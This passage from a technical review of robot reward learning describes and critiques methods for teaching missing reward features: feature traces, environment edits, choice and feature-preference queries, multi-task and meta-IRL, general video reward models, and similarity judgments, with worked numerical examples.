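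FERL asks for traces when its estimate of β for a push falls below a threshold. A small neural network then learns a function φ that turns the robot's raw state into a single number, the value of the new feature. It learns from pairs of states. If s comes before s′ in the same trace, s should have the higher value. The Bradley-Terry model, with φ in place of the reward and β = 1, gives the probability P(s above s′), and the first part of the loss is

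L_order = −Σ log P(s above s′).

If φ differs by 2 between the two states, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss when the order is right and 2.13 when it is wrong.

L_order compares states only within a trace, so it would accept a φ that is much higher at the start of one trace than at the start of another. FERL therefore also pairs the starting points of different traces with each other, and does the same with their end points. The network should be unable to tell which state in such a pair has more of the feature:

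L_match = −Σ [ log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s) ].

A pair adds 1.39 to this loss, the minimum, if its two values are equal, and 2.25 if they differ by 2. The matched pairs also help the network learn which differences to ignore. If one trace starts just above the laptop and another starts half a metre higher, both starts should get the same value, so the feature can't simply be height. The total loss is L_order + λ·L_match.

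A trace of five states gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 ordered pairs. In their longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues report an average of 31 states per trace, which makes 465 pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. They give only 90 pairs of matched endpoints. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these, the researchers include each matched pair five times and set λ to 10, so the 90 pairs count as 4,500. The count of 4,650 overstates how much information the network gets, because all 465 pairs from one trace describe a single movement.

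For some features, there is no path along which the value falls steadily from its highest to its lowest. The person can then state that a trace starts or ends at, say, 30% of the feature's range.

After training, FERL rescales φ, adds it to the feature list with a weight of zero, and updates that weight using its usual rule for corrections. Since the push lowered φ, which is high over the laptop, the weight becomes negative, and the arm plans a path around the laptop. The 2022 paper adds an offline version for a robot with an empty feature list. The person teaches each feature in turn, then gives a few demonstrations, and maximum-entropy IRL infers the weights from those demonstrations.

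### How good are the taught features?

Bobu and colleagues tried six features on a seven-joint arm:

- height above the table
- how far the cup tilts
- closeness to a laptop, within 0.3 metres
- the same laptop feature, tested with the laptop in a new position
- closeness to a person, which counts more in front of them than at their side
- closeness to either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, to the line between them

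A person who knew the algorithm gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. Because every feature had an exact formula, the researchers could compare learned and true values in 10,000 states spread across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

As the number of traces grew, the error fell significantly and the results depended less on which traces the network received. Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. With ten traces, the network reproduced most of the features closely, but only the general shape of the one about two objects.

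Twelve people with technical backgrounds, all new to FERL, then taught the table, laptop and person features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. Their features were far closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference between novices and experts was not significant (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference, and the researchers expect novices to do somewhat worse. Several participants wrote that they knew what they wanted to show but found it hard to do with a mouse. Those who taught all three features better than average were more certain of their success before seeing the result (p = 0.001), so people may have some sense of whether their teaching went well.

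Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, tested the table, laptop and person features again on a different robot arm. They gave traces both on the physical arm and on a virtual one seen through a headset. The virtual arm is more practical because a trace has to start in a bad state, such as a full cup held over a laptop or turned upside down. Errors were comparable between the two, though for the laptop feature they were lower on average with the headset, which showed a translucent column above the laptop to mark where a trace should start.

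When taught to keep away from a person, both versions learned a wider zone than the formula specified. Ngui and colleagues suggest that the teacher wanted the robot farther away than the formula did. If so, part of the measured error comes from the formula, and the traces matched the teacher's preference better. However, the researchers made all the traces themselves, so this is little evidence of how well novices would teach.

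### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tested whether learned features led to a better reward on three tasks, where the arm lacked the laptop, table or person feature, respectively. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and no weight to a second known feature, the cup's tilt. FERL received up to ten traces and a push. They compared it with deep IRL, a neural network that learned the reward from up to ten demonstrations of the whole task. The network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

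The researchers used three measures. They compared the learned reward with the true one across the 10,000 states, after scaling both to between 0 and 1. They planned paths for 100 pairs of start and goal positions and scored them with the true reward. They also took the paths that were best under the true reward and calculated how probable they were under each learned reward. They then repeated the comparison with the offline version, on tasks whose true reward had one, two or three features.

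| Measure | FERL against deep IRL, one feature missing | FERL against deep IRL, every feature taught |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Lower with every amount of data | Lower overall, though deep IRL also learned the one-feature reward well with enough data |
| True reward of planned paths | Higher | No significant difference overall; higher with two or three features |
| Probability of the best paths | Higher | Similar with one feature; higher with two or three |

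When one feature was missing, FERL's error also kept falling as it got more traces, while extra demonstrations did not consistently improve deep IRL. Bobu and colleagues give several reasons for the advantage. A trace covers states that no good demonstration would visit, such as those directly over the laptop. It also shows the order of individual states, while a demonstration only shows that a path was good as a whole. Finally, traces teach the feature separately from how much it should count in the reward.

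These results are less general than they look, for two reasons. The true reward was always a weighted sum of features that could be taught one at a time, which is the form FERL assumes. The repeated runs also drew different subsets from the same small pool of expert traces and demonstrations, so the low p-values show that the result is stable across those subsets, but not that it would hold with other teachers.

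The novices' features are a harder test. FERL still learned a much more accurate reward than deep IRL when a novice had taught the one missing feature (p < 0.0001), but it had no reliable advantage when novices had taught every feature. The first case added one noisy feature to a set of exact ones, whereas in the second no feature was exact and the noise in up to three of them added up. Deep IRL had the advantage of learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices worked with a mouse. But FERL also had expert help, because experts supplied the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights. No novice taught a complete reward alone, which is what the coffee cup's owner would have to do with a new robot.

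### What the designers still supplied

FERL replaces the hand-crafted formula for a feature with a network, but people still choose the network's inputs. The fullest description of the arm and its surroundings uses 97 numbers for each state: seven joint angles, 27 coordinates of joints and objects, and 63 numbers for the joints' rotations. Many of these repeat the same information, and the network often learned spurious correlations among them. Bobu and colleagues kept only the 27 coordinates and the nine numbers for the gripper's rotation.

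Training on all 36 numbers still caused trouble, so for the main experiments the researchers used either positions or orientations, depending on the feature. The network learning about the cup's tilt received only orientations, and the one learning about the laptop received only positions. The researchers had therefore already decided part of what the traces were supposed to teach. Given all 36 numbers, the network did markedly worse on the person feature and the moved laptop. When the researchers reduced the input for the two-object feature from 27 numbers to the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects, the network learned the fine detail it had missed.

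The researchers also tried to automate the choice. Their program trains one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and keeps the one that better predicts the order of states in the other half. It picked the right network about 85% of the time. This fixed the problem on average but made the results more variable, because a wrong pick ruins the feature. They suggest asking the person which kind of input matters instead. An owner could probably answer that for a cup's tilt.

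### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some spurious correlations come from how a person teaches the feature. A person who leads the robot arm away from a laptop also leads it away from anything beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a cup stood beside the laptop, and neither FERL nor any of three new models learned from traces made with the arm that the laptop mattered and the cup didn't.

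Their remedy is to replay the same arm motion while the person moves the laptop. The motion doesn't change, so only the laptop's position can explain the difference. To learn from such a trace, a model has to treat moving the laptop away from the gripper like moving the gripper away from the laptop. One of the new models does this by design. It receives each object's position relative to the gripper, its distance, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open or hot. A network scores each object separately, and a smooth maximum combines the scores.

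Trained on traces made by moving the laptop, this model learned a feature close to the true one, even when the laptop was in a new place. FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop. The other two models, which infer the relations between objects, marked too wide an area as bad.

Those two models did better on a conditional preference: avoid the laptop only when the cup is open. The person gave ordinary traces with the cup open, and traces with the cup closed along which the feature should stay constant. Both models learned to ignore the laptop almost perfectly when the cup was closed. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input didn't include whether the cup was open.

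The better lessons therefore relied on some hand-crafting again. Ngui and colleagues wrote the relations for their most consistent model by hand, along with the list of types and attributes. They also made the traces themselves and have yet to run a study with other people.

### Learning the feature from choices

A person who can't demonstrate a feature may still recognise behaviour she likes. Katz and colleagues relied on this in their driving study when they added a neural-network feature to the four hand-coded ones. Each driver answered 100 questions about which of two trajectories was better. The researchers used the answers to set initial weights for the hand-coded features. They then trained the network to predict 70 of the answers, adjusting the weights every 20 rounds. They used the other 30 answers to select the best five of 40 training runs.

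The gains in accuracy were measured on a separate set of 75 questions that was the same for everyone. The only driver without a gain was the one whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. That driver's best trajectory under the new reward was also the only unsafe one, so an unneeded feature can do harm. A second learned feature mostly duplicated the first.

The drivers were expressing their own preferences, which is rare in this literature, and nobody had to name anything. But the learned feature had no name either, so the researchers had to plot the network's output to find out what it had learned. It usually mixed speed, heading and distance from the other car. Every trajectory in a question was the best one for some set of weights on the four hand-coded features, so two options would differ only by accident in something the designers had overlooked. The method is therefore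 better at refining known concerns than at discovering new ones.

### Asking which features drove the choice

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people about individual features as well as their overall choice. In their main task, people compare two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They say which mushroom is better, which value of each feature they prefer, and, in their own words, which features mattered. The training loss gives equal weight to predicting the choice of mushroom and predicting the choices between feature values.

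The description can be used to generate more comparisons. If someone doesn't mention a feature, the method assumes it had no influence, swaps its values between the two options and keeps the same answer. Suppose the first number is the amount of poison, and a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of it. The method then adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). If five of the six features differ and go unmentioned, swapping every combination of them turns one comparison into 32, including the original.

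Suppose the reward is linear, and let a be the part of the reward difference that comes from the mentioned features and b the part from the unmentioned ones. The original comparison depends on a + b and the swapped one on a − b. For any given a, the reward fits the two comparisons together best when b is zero. The swaps therefore push the weights of unmentioned features towards zero, unless other answers show that those features matter.

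That is correct only if people mention everything that matters. The coffee cup's owner might say that she chose a motion because of the laptop, and not mention the cup's tilt because the cup was nearly upright in both motions. Peng and colleagues limit the effect of such omissions by swapping only the values that occur in the pair. Swapping two small tilts gives only weak evidence about tilt. A version that inserted any possible value would teach the arm that she would choose the same motion with the cup upside down.

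In simulations with perfect answers, the full method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The method also did better on a flight-booking task with 20 reward functions, where earlier participants had described their preferences in sentences such as "more stops good". GPT-4 converted those sentences into lists of relevant features.

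A study with 36 people confirmed the mushroom results, but its findings about effort are puzzling. The 12 people who compared mushrooms and features took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and were more likely to find it hard to describe their preferences. The 12 who also wrote descriptions showed neither difference. Extra work can't have made the task easier, so chance differences between small groups are a likely explanation.

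### Do people know what to teach?

All of these methods except that of Katz and colleagues require a person to identify what she cares about and to vary or name it separately. The experiments hardly test whether people can do this. Bobu and colleagues described each feature to their participants and showed them a three-dimensional picture of the one they practised on. Peng and colleagues gave their participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty a mushroom was. Both studies show that people can teach a feature they have been given, which is easier than noticing that one is missing.

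Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just pushed the arm probably knows why. That is plausible for a single push, but the first study by Merker and colleagues gives reason for doubt. In one condition, the arm showed what it had learned, so that people could see its mistakes, and then asked for new demonstrations. These new demonstrations changed the learned reward by −0.016, no better than demonstrations without guidance, even though participants knew all the goals of the task. Showing a whole task is harder than giving a trace, so people might do better with FERL. But the help that worked in that study was naming the neglected feature, which a robot can't do for a feature it doesn't have.

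Some preferences may not suit a separate lesson. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which people may find too abstract to trace, and strict limits, which jump from acceptable to unacceptable. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounce, colour or size. Teaching in words is also difficult, because a phrase such as "too close" has to correspond to something the robot measures.

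The system also has to catch a badly taught feature before the arm acts on it. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the new feature explains the person's input, or showing the person the feature and letting them reject it. In their study, participants who saw the learned features became more confident that they had taught well, but these participants already knew what the features should look like. An owner who only vaguely senses that something is wrong may find it easier to say whether two motions seem alike or when a known feature matters more.

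## How are features learned across many tasks, and when do they carry over to new ones?

People may act on a feature in many tasks even if they can't name or trace it. For example, someone who keeps cups, watering cans and wet cloths away from a laptop gives evidence about the same feature each time, although the tasks have little else in common. A learner trained on all these tasks together could acquire that feature without anyone defining it.

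### One representation, many heads

The usual design for this is multi-task reward learning. A network φ turns the raw state into k features that all tasks share. Each task t has its own head, a list of k weights wₜ, and the reward for that task is

rₜ(s) = wₜ·φ(s).

If the data are comparisons, training minimises one joint loss,

L(φ, w₁, …, w_T) = −Σₜ Σ log P(chosen over rejected, under rₜ),

where the inner sum runs over the comparisons from task t and P is the Bradley-Terry model. Every comparison adjusts the weights of its own task and the shared φ.

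A new task gets a new head. The learner can keep φ frozen and fit only the head's k numbers, or it can also fine-tune φ from its current values. Fine-tuning can add features that φ lacks, but it takes more data and may damage the features φ already has from the other tasks.

The learned features are unlabeled, and the rewards don't determine them uniquely. Doubling every output of φ and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, as does any reversible linear mixing of the features if the weights are adjusted to compensate. The distance from the laptop might therefore be the sum of two outputs that mean nothing separately, so nobody can check the signs of the weights the way Abbeel and Ng did for their simulated drivers.

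### Starting points and task variables

Meta-learning also aims to learn a new task from little data. Some methods instead train a shared starting point for the whole reward network, from which a few steps of ordinary training lead to a good reward for any one task. Others use a single reward function for all tasks and train a second network to turn a demonstration into a task variable, a short code that the reward function receives as an extra input.

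An early method shared data between tasks without learning any features. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that related tasks have similar weights. They extended the maximum-entropy update with a term that pulls each task's weights towards the average w̄ over all tasks:

(features in the demonstrations) − (features the current weights predict) − λ(wₜ − w̄).

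The test world was a 9-by-9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver cells. One simulated demonstrator wanted silver, one wanted gold and one wanted both, but their preferences were otherwise the same. The algorithm was not given the cell types, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell. It received 1,000 demonstrations for each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third. Two demonstrations of the third task were enough for near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. Ordinary IRL trained on that task alone needed at least 50, even in its best run.

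However, the learner carried over a reward for each cell of one particular map. If the lava were somewhere else, the average weights would mislead the learner, because no weight represents lava.

Keeping parameters similar across tasks also works poorly for a neural network, because a small change to one parameter can greatly change the reward. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried using meta-learning to train the network's starting parameters, and tested this on a simulated car that had to reach the correct one of two flags. When the correct flag was always on the same side, a few demonstrations were enough without meta-learning. When it switched sides at random, the underlying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method was unreliable even with 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learning version also failed.

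Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had more success. They split each task's demonstrations into two groups and looked for the starting parameters θ that minimise

Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ)),

where the sum runs over tasks, L_train and L_test are the IRL losses on the two groups, and α is a step size. The network with parameters θ doesn't have to be a good reward for any task. It only has to become one after a step of training.

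In the first test, an agent had to reach one object while avoiding two others and keeping to the preferred kind of ground, and the reward network received only pixels. With 100 objects to draw from, there were 161,700 possible sets of three. The demonstrations came from one map and the test used another, with the same objects in different places, so memorising a path didn't help. A network that began from the trained starting point did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even for objects that had not appeared in training. A network trained from scratch needed about 20 to do as well.

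The second test used 1,004 training tasks in simulated houses. The agent had to walk to an object or place, or carry an object elsewhere. The table shows how often it succeeded on new tasks after five demonstrations.

| Reward network | Walking, known houses | Fetching, known houses | Walking, new houses | Fetching, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
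| Trained starting point | 90.7% | 52.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Starting point before any demonstration | 35.3% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 4.3% |

Most of the gain is in the harder task. Xu and colleagues also report a combined success rate of 77.3% in known houses, but their separate figures imply only about 72% and are safer to use. Ordinary pre-training on all the tasks at once did worse than training from scratch, though the pre-trained network had no separate heads. The house images were also heavily preprocessed, with everything in view already labeled as one of 61 object types.

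Both methods need to know which demonstrations belong to the same task. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement by inferring a task variable m from each demonstration and giving it to the reward network. The network could still learn one compromise reward for all tasks without using m. To prevent this, they added a training term that is higher when m can be recovered from the behaviour that the reward produces.

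After one demonstration of a new task, their method performed about as well as imitation methods that also used a task variable. It did better than they did when the researchers changed the environment after the demonstration. In a maze whose barrier had moved to the other side, the imitation methods still followed the old route and scored about −29, while a policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0 and an expert scored −5.4. When two legs of a simulated walking robot were disabled, the imitation methods scored below zero, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 153, and an expert scored 331.

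The tasks in each of these worlds differed in only one respect, either the position of the goal or the direction to walk in, so a new task was a new value of something that had already varied in training.

### How much data does sharing save?

In *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) analysed the design with one head per task. They cite evidence that a well-known method for training starting points, the basis for Xu and colleagues' method, works because it learns a useful representation, so the analysis may also be relevant to meta-learning.

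In the simplest case, φ is linear and turns d raw inputs into k features. There are T training tasks with n₁ examples each, and the new task has n₂. The learner fits φ and all the heads jointly, freezes φ, and fits a new head. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its average error on the new task, beyond what the best possible predictor would make, is at most

σ² · ( dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂ ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The first term is the cost of learning φ, which all n₁T training examples share. The second is the cost of learning k weights. A learner that starts from scratch has to find d weights from the new examples alone, at a cost of σ²·d/n₂.

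Suppose that the coffee arm's state has 100 numbers, that four combinations of them matter, and that there are 20 training tasks with 1,000 examples each. The new task has 40 examples. In units of σ², the bound is

100·4/(1,000·20) + 4/40 = 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12.

The formula for starting from scratch gives 100/40 = 2.5, and 40 examples are too few to determine 100 weights. Reaching 0.12 that way would take about 830 examples. But if φ stays frozen, more examples of the new task reduce only the 0.10 term. The 0.02 term comes from errors in φ, which a new head can't correct.

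The theorem requires at least twice as many training tasks as features, and the number of examples per training task, n₁, must be well above d. Each training task must therefore have enough examples to be learned on its own, so learning shared features reduces only the number of examples needed for the new task.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, showed that tasks with very little data can also contribute. Their bound depends only on the total number of training examples N:

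dk²/N + k/n₂.

With N = 20,000, this gives 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, which is weaker than Du and colleagues' bound. But it would be the same for 2,000 tasks with ten examples each, far too few to learn any single task. Their algorithm averages y²·x·xᵀ over all the examples, where x is the input and y the answer, and keeps the k directions in which the result is largest. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, this average approaches

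c·I + 2·(average of bₜbₜᵀ),

where c is a constant, I is the identity matrix, and bₜ lists task t's weights on the raw inputs. It is larger than c only in the directions that some task uses.

Both papers prove their results for regression, where every answer is a number plus noise. A comparison records only which option was chosen, and the states in a demonstration are not independent examples. Du and colleagues mention a follow-up by Tripuraneni and others that covers other losses and nonlinear heads, so a similar reduction in the data needed is plausible for comparisons.

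Abbeel and Ng's earlier guarantee for imitation assumes the features are given. Haug and colleagues bound the performance loss from incomplete features, and a learned linear φ can replace the worldview matrix A in their bound. The teaching risk is then the length of the part of the new task's weights that φ cannot express. Neither result establishes how many tasks are needed to learn a good φ.

The regression bounds also limit only the average error on inputs typical of the new task. Du and colleagues assume that the training inputs vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do. An optimiser can easily break this assumption by finding unusual behaviour, as happened with the rewards Tien and colleagues trained, which were accurate but exploitable.

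### What the training tasks have to cover

The savings depend on a diversity condition, which requires that the training tasks together depend on every feature a new task might need. The table gives the true weights for four household tasks. To keep the example small, it has fewer tasks than Du and colleagues' theorem requires.

| Feature | Carry a bowl of soup | Carry a candle | Wipe the table | Slide a plate across |
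|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Height above table | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Uprightness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A representation with height, uprightness and any third feature fits these tasks perfectly. Nothing in the training data makes φ encode the laptop, and more examples of the same four tasks would not change that. Unless φ happens to encode the laptop, no new head can make the arm keep coffee away from it. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that in such a case no method can recover the missing feature, because the data contain no information about it.

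Du and colleagues state the condition in terms of the singular values of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the tasks use each direction in the space of features. The square of the smallest singular value must be at least about T/k, here 4/3. The rows of this matrix are perpendicular, so the squared singular values are the sums of squares of the rows, which are 0, 2 and 2. If we replace the plate with a task that depends only on staying clear of the laptop, such as misting a plant next to it, and give distance from the laptop a weight of 1, the sums become 1, 1 and 2. The smallest is then close to the required 4/3.

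The tasks have to combine the features in different proportions, not just use each feature somewhere. Suppose a phone always lies on the desk too, and every task gives distance from the phone the same weight as distance from the laptop. φ then needs to encode only the sum of the two distances, and a later owner who cares only about the laptop can't express that preference using the sum.

Some learners allow any number of features but penalize the use of unfamiliar ones more heavily. Du and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying each feature by its importance b in the training tasks. Under the common penalty on squared weights, a preference of strength v then incurs a penalty of (v/b)². If b is 1 for uprightness and 0.1 for distance from the laptop, the penalty for an equally strong preference is 100 times as large for the laptop. Switching a feature's units from centimetres to metres causes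 the same distortion, and the owner can overcome it with enough evidence.

The choice of tasks thus replaces the designer's feature list. This helps because the designer doesn't have to define distance from a laptop, only to include a task in which it matters. Tasks collected from real homes may also involve concerns that no engineer thought of. But a designer who collects tasks without thinking of laptops can omit the feature just as easily as one who writes a list, and the omission is harder to spot because learned features have no names. The same condition applies when the model has a separate head for each person instead of each task.

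### General-purpose robot reward models

Recent robot reward models train on far more tasks than the early experiments did, without a separate head for each task. The model receives a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and outputs a score for how well the robot is doing. The instruction serves as the task variable, so in principle a new task requires only a new instruction. Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text.

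Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two such models on 45,072 examples drawn from existing robot recordings. Most recordings showed successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. Each example has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

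On 2,831 test examples with human-checked scores, the larger model was off by an average of 0.665 points, compared with 0.892 for the vision-language model it started from and 0.691 for the best of the general-purpose models from 2025. The task descriptions in the test were new, but many of the robots, rooms and camera angles had appeared in training.

The error varied widely between sets of recordings. It was 0.10 on one pick-and-place set and 1.39 on a set in which two arms reach for and unfold a towel. The towel set supplied only 161 training examples, but the model did well on some other sets that supplied about as few.

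Training without the altered instructions and shortened videos raised the smaller model's overall error by about 70%, from 0.845 to 1.450. The error hardly changed on RoboArena, a collection of recordings that already included real failures. The diversity condition helps explain this, because if every video of a certain kind shows a success, no score in the data depends on what a failure looks like.

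Lee and colleagues then used the larger model's scores to train a real robot arm to place a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer, two tasks that were new to the model. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

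Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, sometimes made errors that a person would spot at once. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left the drawer closed and 2 to one that had opened it.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. It labels progress in an expert's recording as rising evenly from 0 to 1. Progress may come and go in a failed attempt, so the model learns only that a successful attempt at the same task is better. It also compares videos of different tasks, and normal videos with copies that run partly backwards. All the videos have the same number of frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

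The test was harder than RoboReward's. It used 976 new recordings from three institutions, with six kinds of robots and hands, including three kinds that were not in Robometer's training data. The researchers checked whether each model's final scores correctly ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at a task. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. The comparison included two models from 2025, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine. Robo-Dopamine normally also receives an image of the goal, but did not in this test.

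| Model | Training recordings or examples | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 300,000 | 0.08 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | 45,000 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | over 1 million | 0.64 |

The number of recordings clearly matters less than other factors. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on progress alone, τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54 without failed attempts and 0.64 with them. Replacing the vision-language model with a smaller network lowered τ to 0.01, which suggests that much of what carries over to new scenes depends on a representation the model had before it was trained on any robot data.

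But that representation isn't sufficient by itself. Robometer scored 0.44 without further training on another set of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. After fine-tuning on that set, Robometer scored 0.80, while the plain vision-language model scored only 0.10. Training only a small set of added parameters gave Robometer 0.79, which suggests its representation needed little change.

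Robometer also gave better results than RoboReward when real robots learned from their scores. It raised a pre-trained robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On a task with two stages, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

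Liang and colleagues expect their model to miss rare kinds of failure and to detect problems such as a weak grip only once they become visible. Scores for RoboReward's generated examples depend only on the final state, so a robot that carried the full coffee cup over its owner's laptop and then put it down in the right place would get full marks. One of the source datasets shows a robot avoiding an obstacle, but it accounts for only 97 training examples, and their scores don't depend on the route either. Robometer's labels reflect how far an attempt got and also don't penalise a risky route.

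A vision-language model can almost certainly recognise a laptop, so its representation may already contain the relevant feature. But the training data lacks examples in which the score depends on that feature, and a million more recordings with the same kind of labels would not add any. Liang and colleagues suggest adding a head trained on safety labels, which would require somebody to decide which states to label as unsafe.

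## Do questions about features work better than training on many tasks?

A learner trained on many tasks learns a feature only if some of those tasks depend on it. Feature traces avoid this problem, but the person has to know which feature to teach. In *SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning), Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to avoid both requirements by asking the person to watch three motions and pick the two that are most alike.

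The idea is that two motions seem alike to a person if they agree on everything she considers important, even if the arm moves quite differently. Her judgment isn't supposed to depend on what she currently wants. She may want her mug far from the laptop one day, and close to it another day to keep the rest of the desk clear, but both preferences use the same feature, the distance between the two. Asking which of two motions she prefers gives no information about a feature with zero weight in the current reward, but asking whether they are similar can.

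### From a similarity judgment to a representation

Let φ turn a whole motion into a short list of numbers, and let d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖² be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the triplet loss is

L = max(d(A, B) − d(A, N) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, N) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when A and B are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin α. It has two terms because either motion in the pair the person chose can serve as the reference.

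Suppose A passes the laptop at a safe distance on the left, B does the same on the right, and N goes straight over it. N lies between A and B in space, so an untrained network might also place it between them. The table shows how one training step of size 0.1 would change the network's outputs if the step could change them directly.

| Motion | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| A, left of the laptop | (0, 0) | (0.6, −0.2) |
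| B, right of the laptop | (2, 0) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| N, over the laptop | (1, 1) | (1, 1.4) |

Before the step, d(A, B) is 4 and the other two distances are 2. With α = 1, each term is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so the loss is 6. After the step, d(A, B) is 0.64 and the other two distances are 2.72, so the loss is 0. Real training updates the network's parameters instead, which also changes the outputs for motions that nobody has judged.

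The answer doesn't show why A and B are alike. They may also share the same height, and only other triplets can separate the two explanations. Answers also depend partly on the person's priorities, or how much each feature counts to them. Take three motions whose distance and tilt are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4). If both features count equally, the first and third are most alike. If distance counts half as much as tilt, the first and second are.

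### Fifty simulated people against ten

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated worlds. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a 5-by-5 grid, and 19 numbers describe each path. The true features are the distances to a laptop and two obstacles, and the robot's final angle. In JacoRobot, a seven-joint arm moves over a table. Each motion has 21 states of 97 numbers, or 2,037 in total. The true features are height above the table, uprightness, distance from a laptop and distance from a person.

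The multi-task baseline learned a shared representation from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, with a separate head for each person. Another baseline learned from one person who gave all four features equal weight. A third, a variational autoencoder, learned to compress and reconstruct motions without any human answers. The last was a network with random parameters. SIRL received between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. The preference-trained baselines received the same total number of comparisons, so there were fewer comparisons per person with 50 people than with 10.

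The researchers evaluated each representation in two ways. To measure feature-prediction error, they froze the representation and fitted a linear layer to predict the true features of new motions. To measure preference accuracy, they used the representation to learn 20 new rewards from 10 to 190 comparisons each, and checked how many held-out comparisons each reward predicted correctly.

With enough similarity answers, SIRL did better than every baseline on both measures in both worlds, but with only 100 in JacoRobot, its preference accuracy was no better than chance. Starting from the autoencoder helped in GridRobot but hurt in JacoRobot once there were enough similarity answers, probably because reconstructing thousands of correlated numbers is a poor guide to what people care about.

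In GridRobot, training on 50 people predicted the true features less well than training on 10, and even less well than the random network. This is because the budget was fixed at 1,000 comparisons, so each of the 50 people supplied only 20, compared with 100 each for the group of 10. Also, there are only four features, and ten people with varied weights already combine them in enough different proportions to satisfy the diversity condition, so another 40 people add little variety. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for demonstrations. Going from two training tasks to four improved performance at stacking blocks, but adding tasks made almost no difference to pulling a lever.

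In theory, having little data per task needn't be a problem, because Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound depends only on the total number of examples. But that bound is for a linear representation and a special-purpose algorithm. A neural network can fit 20 comparisons per head in many ways that have nothing to do with the shared features. The experimental result is therefore evidence against training this way on a small budget, not against using many people.

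*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) avoids dividing the labels this way. It first trains a shared representation on unlabelled motions from all users by predicting how the state will change next. It then uses preference labels only to train the reward on top of that representation. However, a feature that helps predict movement may not matter to people.

### Why a random representation can win

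Networks that started with random parameters often predicted preferences more accurately than networks already trained on other people's preferences. This makes sense because every baseline could keep adjusting its representation while it learned a new reward. Only SIRL kept its representation frozen, which worked better for it. A network with random parameters therefore learned the new reward from scratch, whereas a preference-trained network started with whatever it had learned from earlier people, including any spurious features. The preference-trained network might also have merged features that a later person needs to keep apart, since the sum of all four features is enough to predict the choices of someone who weighs them equally.

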